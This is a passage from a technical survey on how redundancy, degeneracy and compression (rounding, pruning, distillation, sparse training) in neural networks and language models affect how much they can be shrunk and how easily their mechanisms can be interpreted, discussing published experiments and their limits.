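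How far a model can shrink depends partly on how much of it stores facts and how much stores procedures. Halving the number of weights roughly halves the capacity for arbitrary facts. If facts filled more than half of the original's capacity, the smaller model can't hold them all, however good its training. A procedure that occupies many weights might work just as well with far fewer. This may be partly why the Minitron student in the previous section was less confident about obscure facts than its teacher but continued number sequences just as well.

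Facts may also be hard to locate. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer from a nearly full model could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They compare the model to a combination lock, whose parts all have to work together. They left the details out of the paper, so this is only a preliminary indication that facts in a full model are spread across layers.

### Counting equivalent weight settings

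Urdshals and colleagues instead ask how precisely someone must specify the weights to get a good enough model. If many settings of the weights give nearly the same loss, a rough specification will do.

The theory starts with the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

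where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The multiplicity m makes only a small correction. Three loss functions with two weights, each between −1 and 1, show how λ works:

| Extra loss | Acceptable region | Area of the region | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc | Proportional to ε | 1 |
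| w₁² | A strip, with w₂ free | Proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | A wider strip, with w₂ free | Proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, the first strip's by a factor of 10 and the second strip's by a factor of about 3. For a model with d weights, λ is d/2 if there is no degeneracy and smaller if there is.

To convert volume into bits, Urdshals and colleagues imagine sending a large amount of text to someone who already has the model's architecture. The sender uses a two-part code, first specifying the weights and then encoding the text with the model's predictions. Specifying the weights takes log₂(total volume / V(ε)) bits. For example, if one in every million settings of the weights is good enough, 20 bits will identify one.

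More precise weights make the first part of the message longer but the second part shorter. With n independent pieces of text, the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, compared with an ideal code based on the true probabilities of the text, the whole message is then longer by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded amount

The first term dominates for large n. Each doubling of the data justifies another half a bit of precision per weight when λ = d/2, but only an eighth of a bit when λ = d/8.

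A less formal argument connects this to rounding. A grid with spacing h divides the space of weights into cells with volume h^d. Setting that volume equal to ε^λ, and ignoring constants and the multiplicity, gives the number of bits per weight:

b* = (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

If ε = 2⁻⁸, then log₂(1/ε) = 8, so a model with λ = d/2 needs 4 bits per weight and one with λ = d/8 needs 1 bit. With 8 billion weights each, the first model needs 32 gigabits and the second needs 8.

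However, ordinary rounding may need more than b* bits per weight. In the second example in the table, with ε = 2⁻⁸, the strip is about 2⁻⁴ wide on each side of zero. The first weight needs roughly 4 bits and the second needs none, so the average is 2, as the formula predicts. But giving each weight 2 bits would fail, because the grid would be too coarse for the first. Comparing volumes doesn't guarantee that a grid cell fits inside the acceptable region, and Urdshals and colleagues present the comparison only as a substitute for that stricter condition. In a real model, the free directions may also involve combinations of many weights, which rounding each weight separately can't exploit.

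### Tests on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, using copies saved at different points in training. They rounded each copy's weights to fewer and fewer levels until its loss rose by 0.5, then compared the number of levels at that point with an estimate of λ. Over a large part of training, the two increased together along a nearly straight line, with R² of at least 0.98. They left some of the saved copies out of the fits.

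The tolerance of 0.5 was generous. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, an increase of that size multiplies perplexity by about 1.65, for example from 20 to 33. The theory describes very small tolerances, far below 0.5, although Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves at other tolerances.

The formula predicts that b*, the logarithm of the number of levels, should increase in proportion to λ, so the number itself should increase exponentially. The main figure instead shows a straight line for the number itself. Over a narrow range both relationships can look straight, so the result supports a link between λ and compressibility better than it supports this particular formula.

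The estimated λ also rose steadily during training in most of the models, and plotting the number of levels against training time gave similar curves. The experiment therefore can't rule out that λ and sensitivity to rounding both grow with training for separate reasons. Results for other kinds of compression were less regular. Low-rank truncation mostly followed the expected pattern, but the largest model's results levelled off late in training. Deleting attention heads gave loss curves that were too uneven to compare with λ.

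The estimates of λ are a more serious problem. The researchers estimate it by repeatedly changing the weights at random, moving them back towards values with lower loss, and measuring how much higher the loss is on average. The result depends on the size of the random changes and other settings, and the method's theoretical guarantees don't all apply to neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and they call these estimates unrealistic.

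Analysts can't yet use these estimates to work out how many bits a released model needs. For example, with a value of 500 and ε = 2⁻⁸, the formula would give 500 × 8 = 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte, for the whole of Pythia-6.9B. The estimates may still be useful for comparing copies of one model under fixed settings, which is how Urdshals and colleagues use them.

The theory also assumes that data points are independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for language. They can partly avoid this problem by treating each long chunk of training text as one data point. But the theory doesn't yet explain abilities that come from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which most released chat models have undergone.

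### Fine-tuning needs few dimensions

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular task. Urdshals and colleagues cite a striking result by Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer from 2021: adjusting just 200 numbers was enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, to 90% of the performance that full fine-tuning achieves. One can write this as

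w = w₀ + Pz

where w₀ contains the original weights, z contains the 200 adjustable numbers, and the fixed matrix P spreads their effect over the model. The smallest number of dimensions that works is the intrinsic dimension of the fine-tuning task.

This number describes only the change to the model. All 335 million original weights are still in w₀, and the 200 numbers would be useless without them. Similarly, editing one line can change a large program's behaviour without making the program any shorter. Urdshals and colleagues say that the relation between the two dimensions is unclear. A small intrinsic dimension is more promising for an analyst who wants to know how fine-tuning changed a model, because the difference may have a compact description even if the original model doesn't.

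### The shortest program for the weights

Another possible measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the weights. A short program can print a repeating pattern, but most random strings need a program about as long as themselves. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so researchers have to approximate it.

Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, compared 200 trained image models, each with up to 100 million weights, with randomly initialised versions. They reduced the weights to binary digits, divided them into small blocks, and estimated each block's complexity from how often very simple computer programs print it. They counted repeats of a block as adding only a little complexity. They interpret the results as evidence that training creates repeated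 structure.

In Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' own smaller experiments, the effect was modest. After training, a simple MLP had 96% of its initial complexity, an image network called ResNet20 had 90% and a small image transformer had 100%. They acknowledge that the measure becomes uninformative for networks with many weights, so the transformer's 100% doesn't show that training left its weights without structure.

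Low complexity isn't always a good sign either. Rounding ResNet20's weights to 2 bits reduced its complexity to 2% of the initial value, but its accuracy fell from 92% to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the description length of SmolLM2-360M, the only language model in their study, rather than an estimate of its complexity. They fine-tuned the model while forcing it to build its weights from a shared set of reusable blocks. When each block was a pair of weights, the description was 2.35 times shorter than a 32-bit file, and perplexity rose from 9.55 to 9.86. That is 13.6 bits per weight, which is more than the 11 or so bits per weight that ordinary BF16 files take up after lossless compression.

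## Does redundancy reveal structure or hide it?

Redundancy can reveal structure in a network's activations and hide it in its weights. If several neurons carry the same information, an analyst has fewer separate quantities to explain, but the individual weights attached to those neurons are partly arbitrary. Back-up parts cause a different problem, because an analyst who removes parts one at a time may find that none seems to matter.

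### Reading a dense code

Marshall and Kirchner use an example from cryptography to support their claim that efficient codes are hard to read. A network could learn to calculate the remainder when g^x is divided by a prime p. For g = 5, x = 6 and p = 23, the answer is 8. This is easy to calculate, but for large, well-chosen primes nobody knows a fast way to work back from the answer to x. If the network's last layer holds only the bits that the answer needs, nobody knows a fast way to recover x from its activations either.

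The example shows that some dense codes are hard to decode. But an analyst usually wants to know what a network does with its input, and working that out is easier than recovering the input from the output. Exponentiation has a short description, so someone who studied this network's weights might still find the network simple to explain.

To estimate how redundant a layer's code is, Marshall and Kirchner record its activations on many inputs and find the directions along which they vary most, a method called principal component analysis (PCA). They rank the directions by variance and fit the formula

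variance of direction k ∝ k^α

The tenth direction has 1% of the first one's variance when α = −2, and 32% when α = −0.5. When variance falls steeply, a few directions carry most of the activity, so the code is redundant.

In an image network, more dropout generally made the fall steeper, and random combinations of neurons then retained more information about the picture. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the fall was shallow in every layer (α above −1), although GPT-2's design includes dropout. Marshall and Kirchner also had GPT-4 explain when single neurons and random combinations of neurons were active, and tested how well another model could predict the activations from the explanations. Predictions were good for the random combinations in the layers where they were poor for single neurons. This suggests that information spread over many neurons can still be readable, but it isn't evidence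 that more redundant layers are easier to read, because it compares two ways of reading the same layers.

Neuroscientists had a similar debate much earlier. Horace Barlow proposed around 1960 that the brain recodes sensory messages to remove redundancy, so that fewer neurons can carry them. He withdrew much of this proposal in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001). About two million nerve fibres leave the human eyes, but the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons, so the brain seems to add redundancy.

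Barlow explains that an animal has to learn how often things occur. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,000 situations its own pattern, but each neuron is then active in about half of them, so no single neuron's activity shows how often any one situation occurs. In the simpler of two models he describes, reliable counting takes roughly as many neurons as there are situations. He concludes that the brain should make hidden redundancy obvious. For example, if lightning and thunder usually occur together, the activity of a single "thunderstorm" neuron can show the connection.

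A sparse autoencoder does something similar for an analyst, since only a few of its many features are active at once. On Barlow's view, it helps to rearrange the redundancy so that it is visible, and compressing it away would make the code harder to use. His argument is about what a brain needs in order to learn, but an analyst also benefits when each element is active for one thing.

### Free parameters in the weights

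Because only the product of W_O and W_V affects an attention head's output, an analyst can count how many of the head's parameters are free. Suppose the model's vectors have 768 entries and the head is 128 wide. W_V and W_O then have 98,304 weights each, or 196,608 together. If C is any invertible 128 × 128 matrix,

(W_O C⁻¹)(C W_V) = W_O W_V

so an engineer can replace W_V with C W_V and W_O with W_O C⁻¹ without changing the model's behaviour. C has 128² = 16,384 entries, so about 8% of the head's parameters are free and say nothing about the computation.

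An analyst can't single out 16,384 weights as the free ones, though, because a different C changes nearly all 196,608 weights together. The analyst can avoid this problem by studying the product of the two matrices. The free share is the head's width divided by twice the vector length, so for a head of the same width it falls to 1.6% in a model with 4,096-entry vectors.

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three further sources of such freedom in trained networks.

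Some activations may depend on others. Suppose neuron C's activation always equals the sum of A's and B's, and a neuron in the next layer weights A by 0.5, B by 0.2 and C by 0.3. Weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 would have the same effect and make it clearer that the neuron needs only two inputs. Each such dependence frees one parameter for every neuron in the next layer.

Some changes may also have no effect on later layers. If those layers use only the difference between two values, an engineer can change the weights to add the same amount to both without changing the output.

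A ReLU, a common type of neuron, passes on its input if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and outputs zero otherwise. Two ReLUs may be synchronised, meaning they are always on for the same inputs. An engineer can then mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, much as with W_V and W_O. Two attention heads that always attend to the same positions can be mixed in a similar way, which adds 2 × 128² = 32,768 free parameters for heads 128 wide.

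Training may remove some of this arbitrariness. Most developers use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero unless they are needed. In the example with neurons A, B and C, the equivalent setting with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.37, 0.07 and 0.43. Weight decay would therefore favour this setting, even though it uses all three neurons and hides the simpler description.

Bushnaq and colleagues define an effective parameter count to measure how many parameters remain once the free ones are left out. They start from a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original. The ordinary training loss wouldn't do, because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss. The effective parameter count at tolerance ε is

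N_eff(ε) = 2λ(ε)

where λ(ε) is the local learning coefficient from the previous section, calculated for the behavioural loss at that tolerance. In simple cases it equals the number of parameters minus the number of free ones. The attention head above would have at most 180,224 effective parameters.

The effective number of parameters depends on how much extra loss is tolerated. Suppose that changing a weight by w adds 0.01w² + w⁴ to the loss. Both terms equal 0.0001 at w = 0.1. The weight counts as half a parameter at tolerances far above 0.0001, where the w⁴ term dominates, and as one parameter at tolerances far below it, where the w² term dominates. Bushnaq and colleagues say that how to choose the tolerance is an open problem.

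Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that degeneracy can point towards structure. If a network consists of separate modules, changing free parameters in one module doesn't restrict the free parameters in another. In a tangled network, changing one free parameter can restrict another. For example, if the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights start at zero, either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. All else being equal, modular networks should therefore be more degenerate, and the theory predicts that training favours degenerate solutions. They acknowledge that the argument could fail if good modular solutions are rare.

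### Testing the remedy

Bushnaq's team proposes describing each layer in new coordinates, called the interaction basis, that omit the free directions. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They applied PCA to each layer's activations and dropped the directions that hardly varied. They then measured how strongly the next layer responded to each remaining direction, dropped those it did not respond to, and rotated the coordinates to try to make each feature interact with only a few features in the next layer. They used PCA alone for comparison.

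| Network | Result compared with PCA |
|---|---|
| Five small transformers that add numbers modulo 113 | Fewer irrelevant features (3 against about 14 in the middle layer, over all five); fewer interactions needed across attention in all five, but across the MLP in only three |
| Five small image classifiers | Fewer interactions needed in every layer; one direction per layer separated animals from vehicles |
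| TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model | Fewer interactions needed in the attention and MLP layers |
| GPT-2 small | Slightly fewer interactions needed in some layers; features no easier to interpret |

The clearest success was with the image classifiers. Setting the animal–vehicle direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which confirmed that the direction represented the difference between animals and vehicles. PCA had spread the same distinction over several directions.

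In GPT-2 small, the first four directions encoded a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. With either method, the team could cut 80 to 95% of the interactions between features while raising the loss by less than 0.1, but the remaining interactions were still too dense to follow. They found no evidence of modules.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language models because it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions. If language models use superposition, no change of coordinates can give each feature its own axis. The method also addresses degeneracy from dependent activations and ignored directions, but not from synchronised neurons. The failure suggests that removing the first two kinds of degeneracy is not enough to make a language model readable, but it doesn't refute the claim that degeneracy hides structure.

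### Back-up parts

Suppose two parts of a model produce a behaviour according to

output = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1. The output is 1. If an analyst removes a, the output is min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1, and the same happens if the analyst removes b. Removing both reduces it to 0. Tests of one part at a time would rate both as unimportant, although the behaviour depends on having at least one of them.

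Redundancy also means that the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour may not be unique. If two parts can each do the same step, an analyst could choose either. For a behaviour with ten steps and two interchangeable parts per step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits, and some pairs of them have no part in common. The two parts might even work differently, for example if one looks up an answer and the other calculates it. Each circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but a full account would have to include both parts of each step and the rule that combines them.

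Testing parts in pairs would find the back-up in this example, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs. If some functions have two back-ups, the analyst would need to test 178 million triples.

In real models, later parts can also change what they do when an earlier part is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

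McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect in most layers and on most prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information they need. The two measures were only weakly correlated, except in late layers. In one example, when attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less.

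Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit. If ablating it makes a later attention layer add 0.9 more and the MLPs subtract 0.5 less, the logit falls by only 0.6. An analyst who looked only at the final output would underestimate the layer's normal contribution by 70%.

The repair was incomplete on average. DeepMind trained the model without dropout, so Marshall and Kirchner's account of redundancy as protection against that kind of noise doesn't explain the repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, also reports self-repair in attention layers. Gupta and colleagues found similar compensation in the rounding experiments described earlier, but less of it in the larger models of two older families. Self-repair may therefore be a smaller obstacle in large models, though one task isn't enough evidence to assume this.

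### Redundancy that does a job

Some apparent redundancy may be error correction, which makes it part of the mechanism. If two parts each fail on 10% of inputs, independently of each other, both fail on only 1%. Removing one part changes nothing on inputs where both work, but it raises the overall failure rate from 1% to 10%.

*Simple versus Short*, an essay on the theory behind the local learning coefficient, considers a program that a machine sometimes misreads. It proves that a symbol adds less to the effective parameter count if the program can recover from errors in reading it. Suppose the machine misreads a symbol with a small probability h. If it reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, the result is wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³, which is about 3h². If the loss is the square of the error probability, it falls from h² to about 9h⁴. This halves the symbol's contribution,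 because a loss proportional to h² counts as one effective parameter and a loss proportional to h⁴ counts as half of one.

The symbol is necessary in both cases, but it adds less to the effective parameter count when the program corrects its errors. A low count can therefore mean that the weights are unused or that the network compensates well for changes to them. An analyst who removes weights that seem redundant might remove this error correction. The essay offers back-up heads only as a possible example, and says that nobody knows whether training neural networks favours error correction.

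A trained model may have errors to correct even though there is no random noise in how its weights are read. With superposition, for instance, reading one feature picks up some interference from features that overlap with it. An early layer's output may also be only a guess, because the model hasn't yet gathered enough context.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be correction of early guesses in unablated models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2. If the two contributions were equally long, the second would cancel a fifth of the first. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero.

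The pattern is learnt, since in OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%. It also responds to the earlier layer, since doubling that layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The next layer cancelled some of the main directions of a layer's contribution almost completely, but strengthened others by about half.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. For example, when processing the last part of "1,808,202", a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, an analyst who studies a single layer could carefully describe features that the next layer removes.

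This mechanism might also cause some of the self-repair seen in ablation experiments. If the next layer normally cancels a fifth of a contribution, removing the contribution also removes the cancellation, so the net loss is only four fifths. But Patrawala and colleagues caution that self-repair may have other causes. They also found no such correction between layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so the many studies of redundancy in GPT-2 may miss a mechanism present in newer models.

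### What can be factored out exactly

An analyst can remove some redundancy without changing the model's output on any input. Removing the rest preserves the output only approximately, or only for certain inputs.

| Redundancy | Exactly removable? | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient storage format | Yes | Ignore it, since the weights are unchanged |
| Mixing between W_V and W_O | Yes | Study their product |
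| Scale of the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron | Yes | Fix one scale for all neurons |
| Dependent activations, ignored directions and synchronised neurons | Only if the pattern is exact, and only on inputs where it holds | Merge or drop them, then check new inputs |
| Surplus precision, small weights and weak layers | No | Remove them and measure the change in behaviour |
| Back-up parts | No | Keep them and test them in combination |
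| Corrections between layers | No | Study neighbouring layers together |
| A smaller student model | No, because its weights are different | Check each finding in the teacher |

The redundancy that can be removed exactly makes up very little of a model. In the 6.4-billion-weight model from the first section, with heads 128 wide, mixing between W_V and W_O accounts for 0.26% of the weights in each layer. A similar freedom between W_Q and W_K could at most double that, and the scale of each neuron adds less than 0.01%. Pruning can remove half of a model's weights with modest losses on some tests, so nearly all of that surplus must be approximate. To remove it, an analyst has to choose a tolerance and a set of inputs, and the simplified model may leave out back-ups or corrections that the original needs on other inputs.

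## Are compressed and sparse models easier to interpret?

Compressing a model to save computation doesn't seem to make it easier to interpret. Researchers have obtained much simpler circuits by retraining models to use fewer connections, or by training them that way from the start. But the resulting models have different weights from the released model, so an analyst would still have to show that the released model works the same way.

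The table sorts the experiments by what they do to the original weights. A dense model is an ordinary one, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero.

| Experiment | What happens to the original weights | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| Compress a finished model | Rounding or deletion changes them | A damaged copy of the original |
| Retrain a finished model to use fewer attention connections | Further training changes them | A new model with similar outputs |
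| Train a sparse model from the start | The experiment doesn't use any | A different model |
| Link a sparse model to a dense one | They stay as they were | The dense model, as far as the link holds |

### Models compressed for efficiency

Pruning should make a network easier to interpret if redundancy hides its structure, and harder if analysts rely on that redundancy. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) found neither effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The number of neurons that respond to a concept people can recognise stayed the same until pruning had removed more than 90% of the weights. An analyst also has to explain the connections between neurons, which this count doesn't include, and pruning left far fewer of them.

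Most experiments on language models have tested only whether an explanation of the original model still fits the compressed one. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used the pruning method Wanda to delete half the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They then compared sparse autoencoders trained on the original models with new ones trained on the pruned models.

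In one test, Gupte and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer in the pruned Gemma with each autoencoder's reconstruction and scored how well this preserved the model's predictions. The old autoencoder scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824. On most other measures the old autoencoders did about as well as the new ones or slightly worse, so an analyst can probably reuse an existing dictionary of features after moderate pruning. But they ran all these tests on pruned models, so the results don't show whether pruning made the features clearer. The autoencoders' own weights were also redundant. For GPT-2's MLP outputs, deleting up to 90% of an autoencoder's weights only slightly increased its error.

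Accurate reconstruction is also a weak test. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied a publicly available autoencoder to Gemma 3 1B after deleting half the model's weights with Wanda. The autoencoder left only 2.4% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. Yet the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it could hardly predict text. The starting value is high for a recent model, which suggests a problem with the measurement, but such a problem is unlikely to explain a 500-fold increase.

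Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders before and after pruning, and looked for pairs of features with similar directions. After Wanda removed 30% of the weights, 67% of the features in Gemma 3 1B and 79% of those in Gemma 2 2B had a match. Autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4% of their features. The pruning comparisons seem to have used the same starting values for both autoencoders, which could account for much of the agreement.

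The same problem affects their most surprising result, that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. When they deleted the 30% of Gemma 3's weights closest to zero, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, against 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features rely on weights that few other features share. But a feature that seldom fires also receives few updates while the autoencoder trains, so it may match only because it has hardly moved from the shared starting point. Survival also didn't indicate importance, since removing a well-matched feature changed the model's output about as much as removing a poorly matched one.

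*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) avoids the matching problem by applying one fixed autoencoder to the same text before and after rounding. Duan counts a feature as surviving if its activations in the original and rounded models have a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving |
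|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | +1.0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | +2.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | +14.7% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | +71.2% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | +371.1% | 14.5% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved, although nearly a fifth of the features fell below the threshold. Most of these features became noisier but did not disappear. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature, a correlation of 0.9 means the noise has about 23% of the feature's original variance (1/0.9² − 1 ≈ 0.23). At 6 bits, none of Gemma's features had a correlation below 0.5. Only 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peak activations survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

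Duan used plain rounding with a single grid for all the weights that feed one output. Better methods reach 4 bits with much less damage to the model's predictions, so a well-made 4-bit file may preserve more features than the table shows. A fixed autoencoder also can't detect features that have moved to new directions, and a new autoencoder might find equally clear features in the rounded model. The result mainly shows that findings from a 16-bit model may not hold for its quantised version.

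Rounding an image classifier's weights can also change the explanations of its answers. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) rounded the weights of five classifiers to 8 and 4 bits. They used LIME, which alters parts of a picture many times to estimate how much each part contributed to the answer. The correlation between the LIME maps before and after rounding was 0.99 at 8 bits and 0.98 at 4 bits for DenseNet161, but 0.23 and 0.11 for EfficientNet-B0. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy nevertheless remained competitive at 8 bits.

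Another method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer to trace the answer back to regions of the picture. It gave EfficientNet-B0 correlations of 0.67 and 0.59. How much an explanation seems to change therefore depends partly on the method used. The networks also only had to tell two categories apart, such as pizza and steak, so any of several visual cues may have been enough for a correct answer.

### Pruning to isolate a mechanism

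An engineer who prunes a model to save computation wants the smallest network that still does everything. An analyst who prunes to isolate a mechanism wants the smallest part that does one thing, and doesn't mind if that part can do nothing else. The engineer therefore minimises the loss on all kinds of text for a given number of weights, while the analyst minimises

loss on one task + c × number of parts kept

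where the constant c sets how much extra loss is worth accepting to remove one more part. The two aims can conflict if, as Marshall and Kirchner argue, a very efficient network reuses each part for many purposes.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) prune a model for one task. They attach a switch to each neuron and each entry in the vectors that the layers read and write. Switching off one of these units fixes its activation at its average over ordinary training text. An optimiser then adjusts the switches, but not the weights, to find the fewest units that keep the task loss at 0.15. At that loss, the right answer typically has a probability of about 86% (e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86).

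An analyst could apply this method to a released model because it leaves the weights unchanged, but the circuits it finds in dense models are large. Gao and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Cao, Sanh and Rush learnt similar switches for dense models and obtained circuits too large to interpret directly. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features can have thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections. Some researchers have therefore tried changing the model to make its circuits smaller.

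### Retraining attention to use fewer connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain finished models so that each attention head draws on very few tokens. In an ordinary head, every token draws at least slightly on each token before it. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each of these connections:

contribution of token j to token i = gate × attention weight × value of token j

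The gate is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The probability that it is open depends on the query and key vectors the head already calculates, so the retrained model can open different gates for different texts. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a fixed limit. The pressure to close gates automatically increases when the loss is below the limit and decreases when it is above.

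The gates remove connections between tokens, not weights. The retrained model still has all its matrices, and its file is no smaller.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before retraining | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits, so their perplexity rose by only about 2% and 4%. In a text of 64 tokens, each head can make 2,080 connections from a token to itself or an earlier one. Keeping 0.22% of these would leave between four and five.

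Circuits became smaller too. In one test, GPT-2 was given a string of letters twice, without the last letter the second time, and had to supply it. Draye and colleagues needed 61 of the original model's 144 heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter, but only nine heads in the retrained model. Across all the tasks and both models, the retrained versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

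They also traced how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is". In the retrained model, five heads carried 80% of the influence of the features for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original. Calculating such a trace took minutes for the retrained model and hours for the original, because the analyst can skip closed gates, which have no influence.

Draye and colleagues take their results to suggest that much of attention's computation is redundant. As with distillation, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a model of the same size can produce similar outputs with far fewer connections. Keeping only the strongest few connections for each token in a finished model, without retraining, breaks it. Retraining took 1.2 million steps for GPT-2 and 400,000 for OLMo, and it also changed the MLPs, which may have taken over some of attention's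 computation.

The original and retrained versions of GPT-2 solve the tasks in partly different ways. On two tasks, choosing a later year and naming the right person, 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both. For single connections, corresponding heads overlapped by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. A circuit found in the retrained model could help an analyst choose which heads to test in the original, but would reveal little about which tokens those heads attend to. Draye and colleagues accept this because they want a simpler model and don't aim to preserve the original's circuits.

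### Training with few weights from the start

Gao and colleagues go further and make the weights themselves sparse throughout training. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A deleted weight can return if a later update makes it large enough, so training also optimises where the connections are. In most places in the network, they also allow only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

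Under this constraint, spreading a concept over more neurons uses up more of the few available connections. Most of the models have eight layers and vectors with 2,048 entries. The models were trained on Python code written by other language models, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple choices about what comes next in a program.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 units and nine connections, and it works as follows:

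1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One, the detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later attention layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value.
3. At the end of the quoted text, the head's query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the token with the largest key, which is the opening mark.
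4. The head copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value raises the probability of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

As an invented example of the attention step, suppose the opening mark has a key of 5, four other tokens have keys of 0, and the query is 1. Attention weights are proportional to e^(query × key), so the opening mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 97% of the attention. If the classifier's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.97 or −0.97.

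The detector, the classifier and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the query is constant. Fixing it at one value for all training text raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation for this task, but over all text it raises the loss by about 18% as much as removing the head's output does.

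An explanation of a circuit is more convincing if it correctly predicts new behaviour, as Gao and colleagues' explanation of another circuit did. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, and one in 10 averages 0.1. But two in 40 average only 0.05, so the explanation predicts that the model will close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. They found that it did, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

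The bracket circuit also contained redundancy, which shows that training with few weights doesn't prevent it. A later attention layer repeated a signal from an earlier one, apparently to amplify it. Gao and colleagues simplified their description of the circuit by deleting the repetition and scaling up the original signal.

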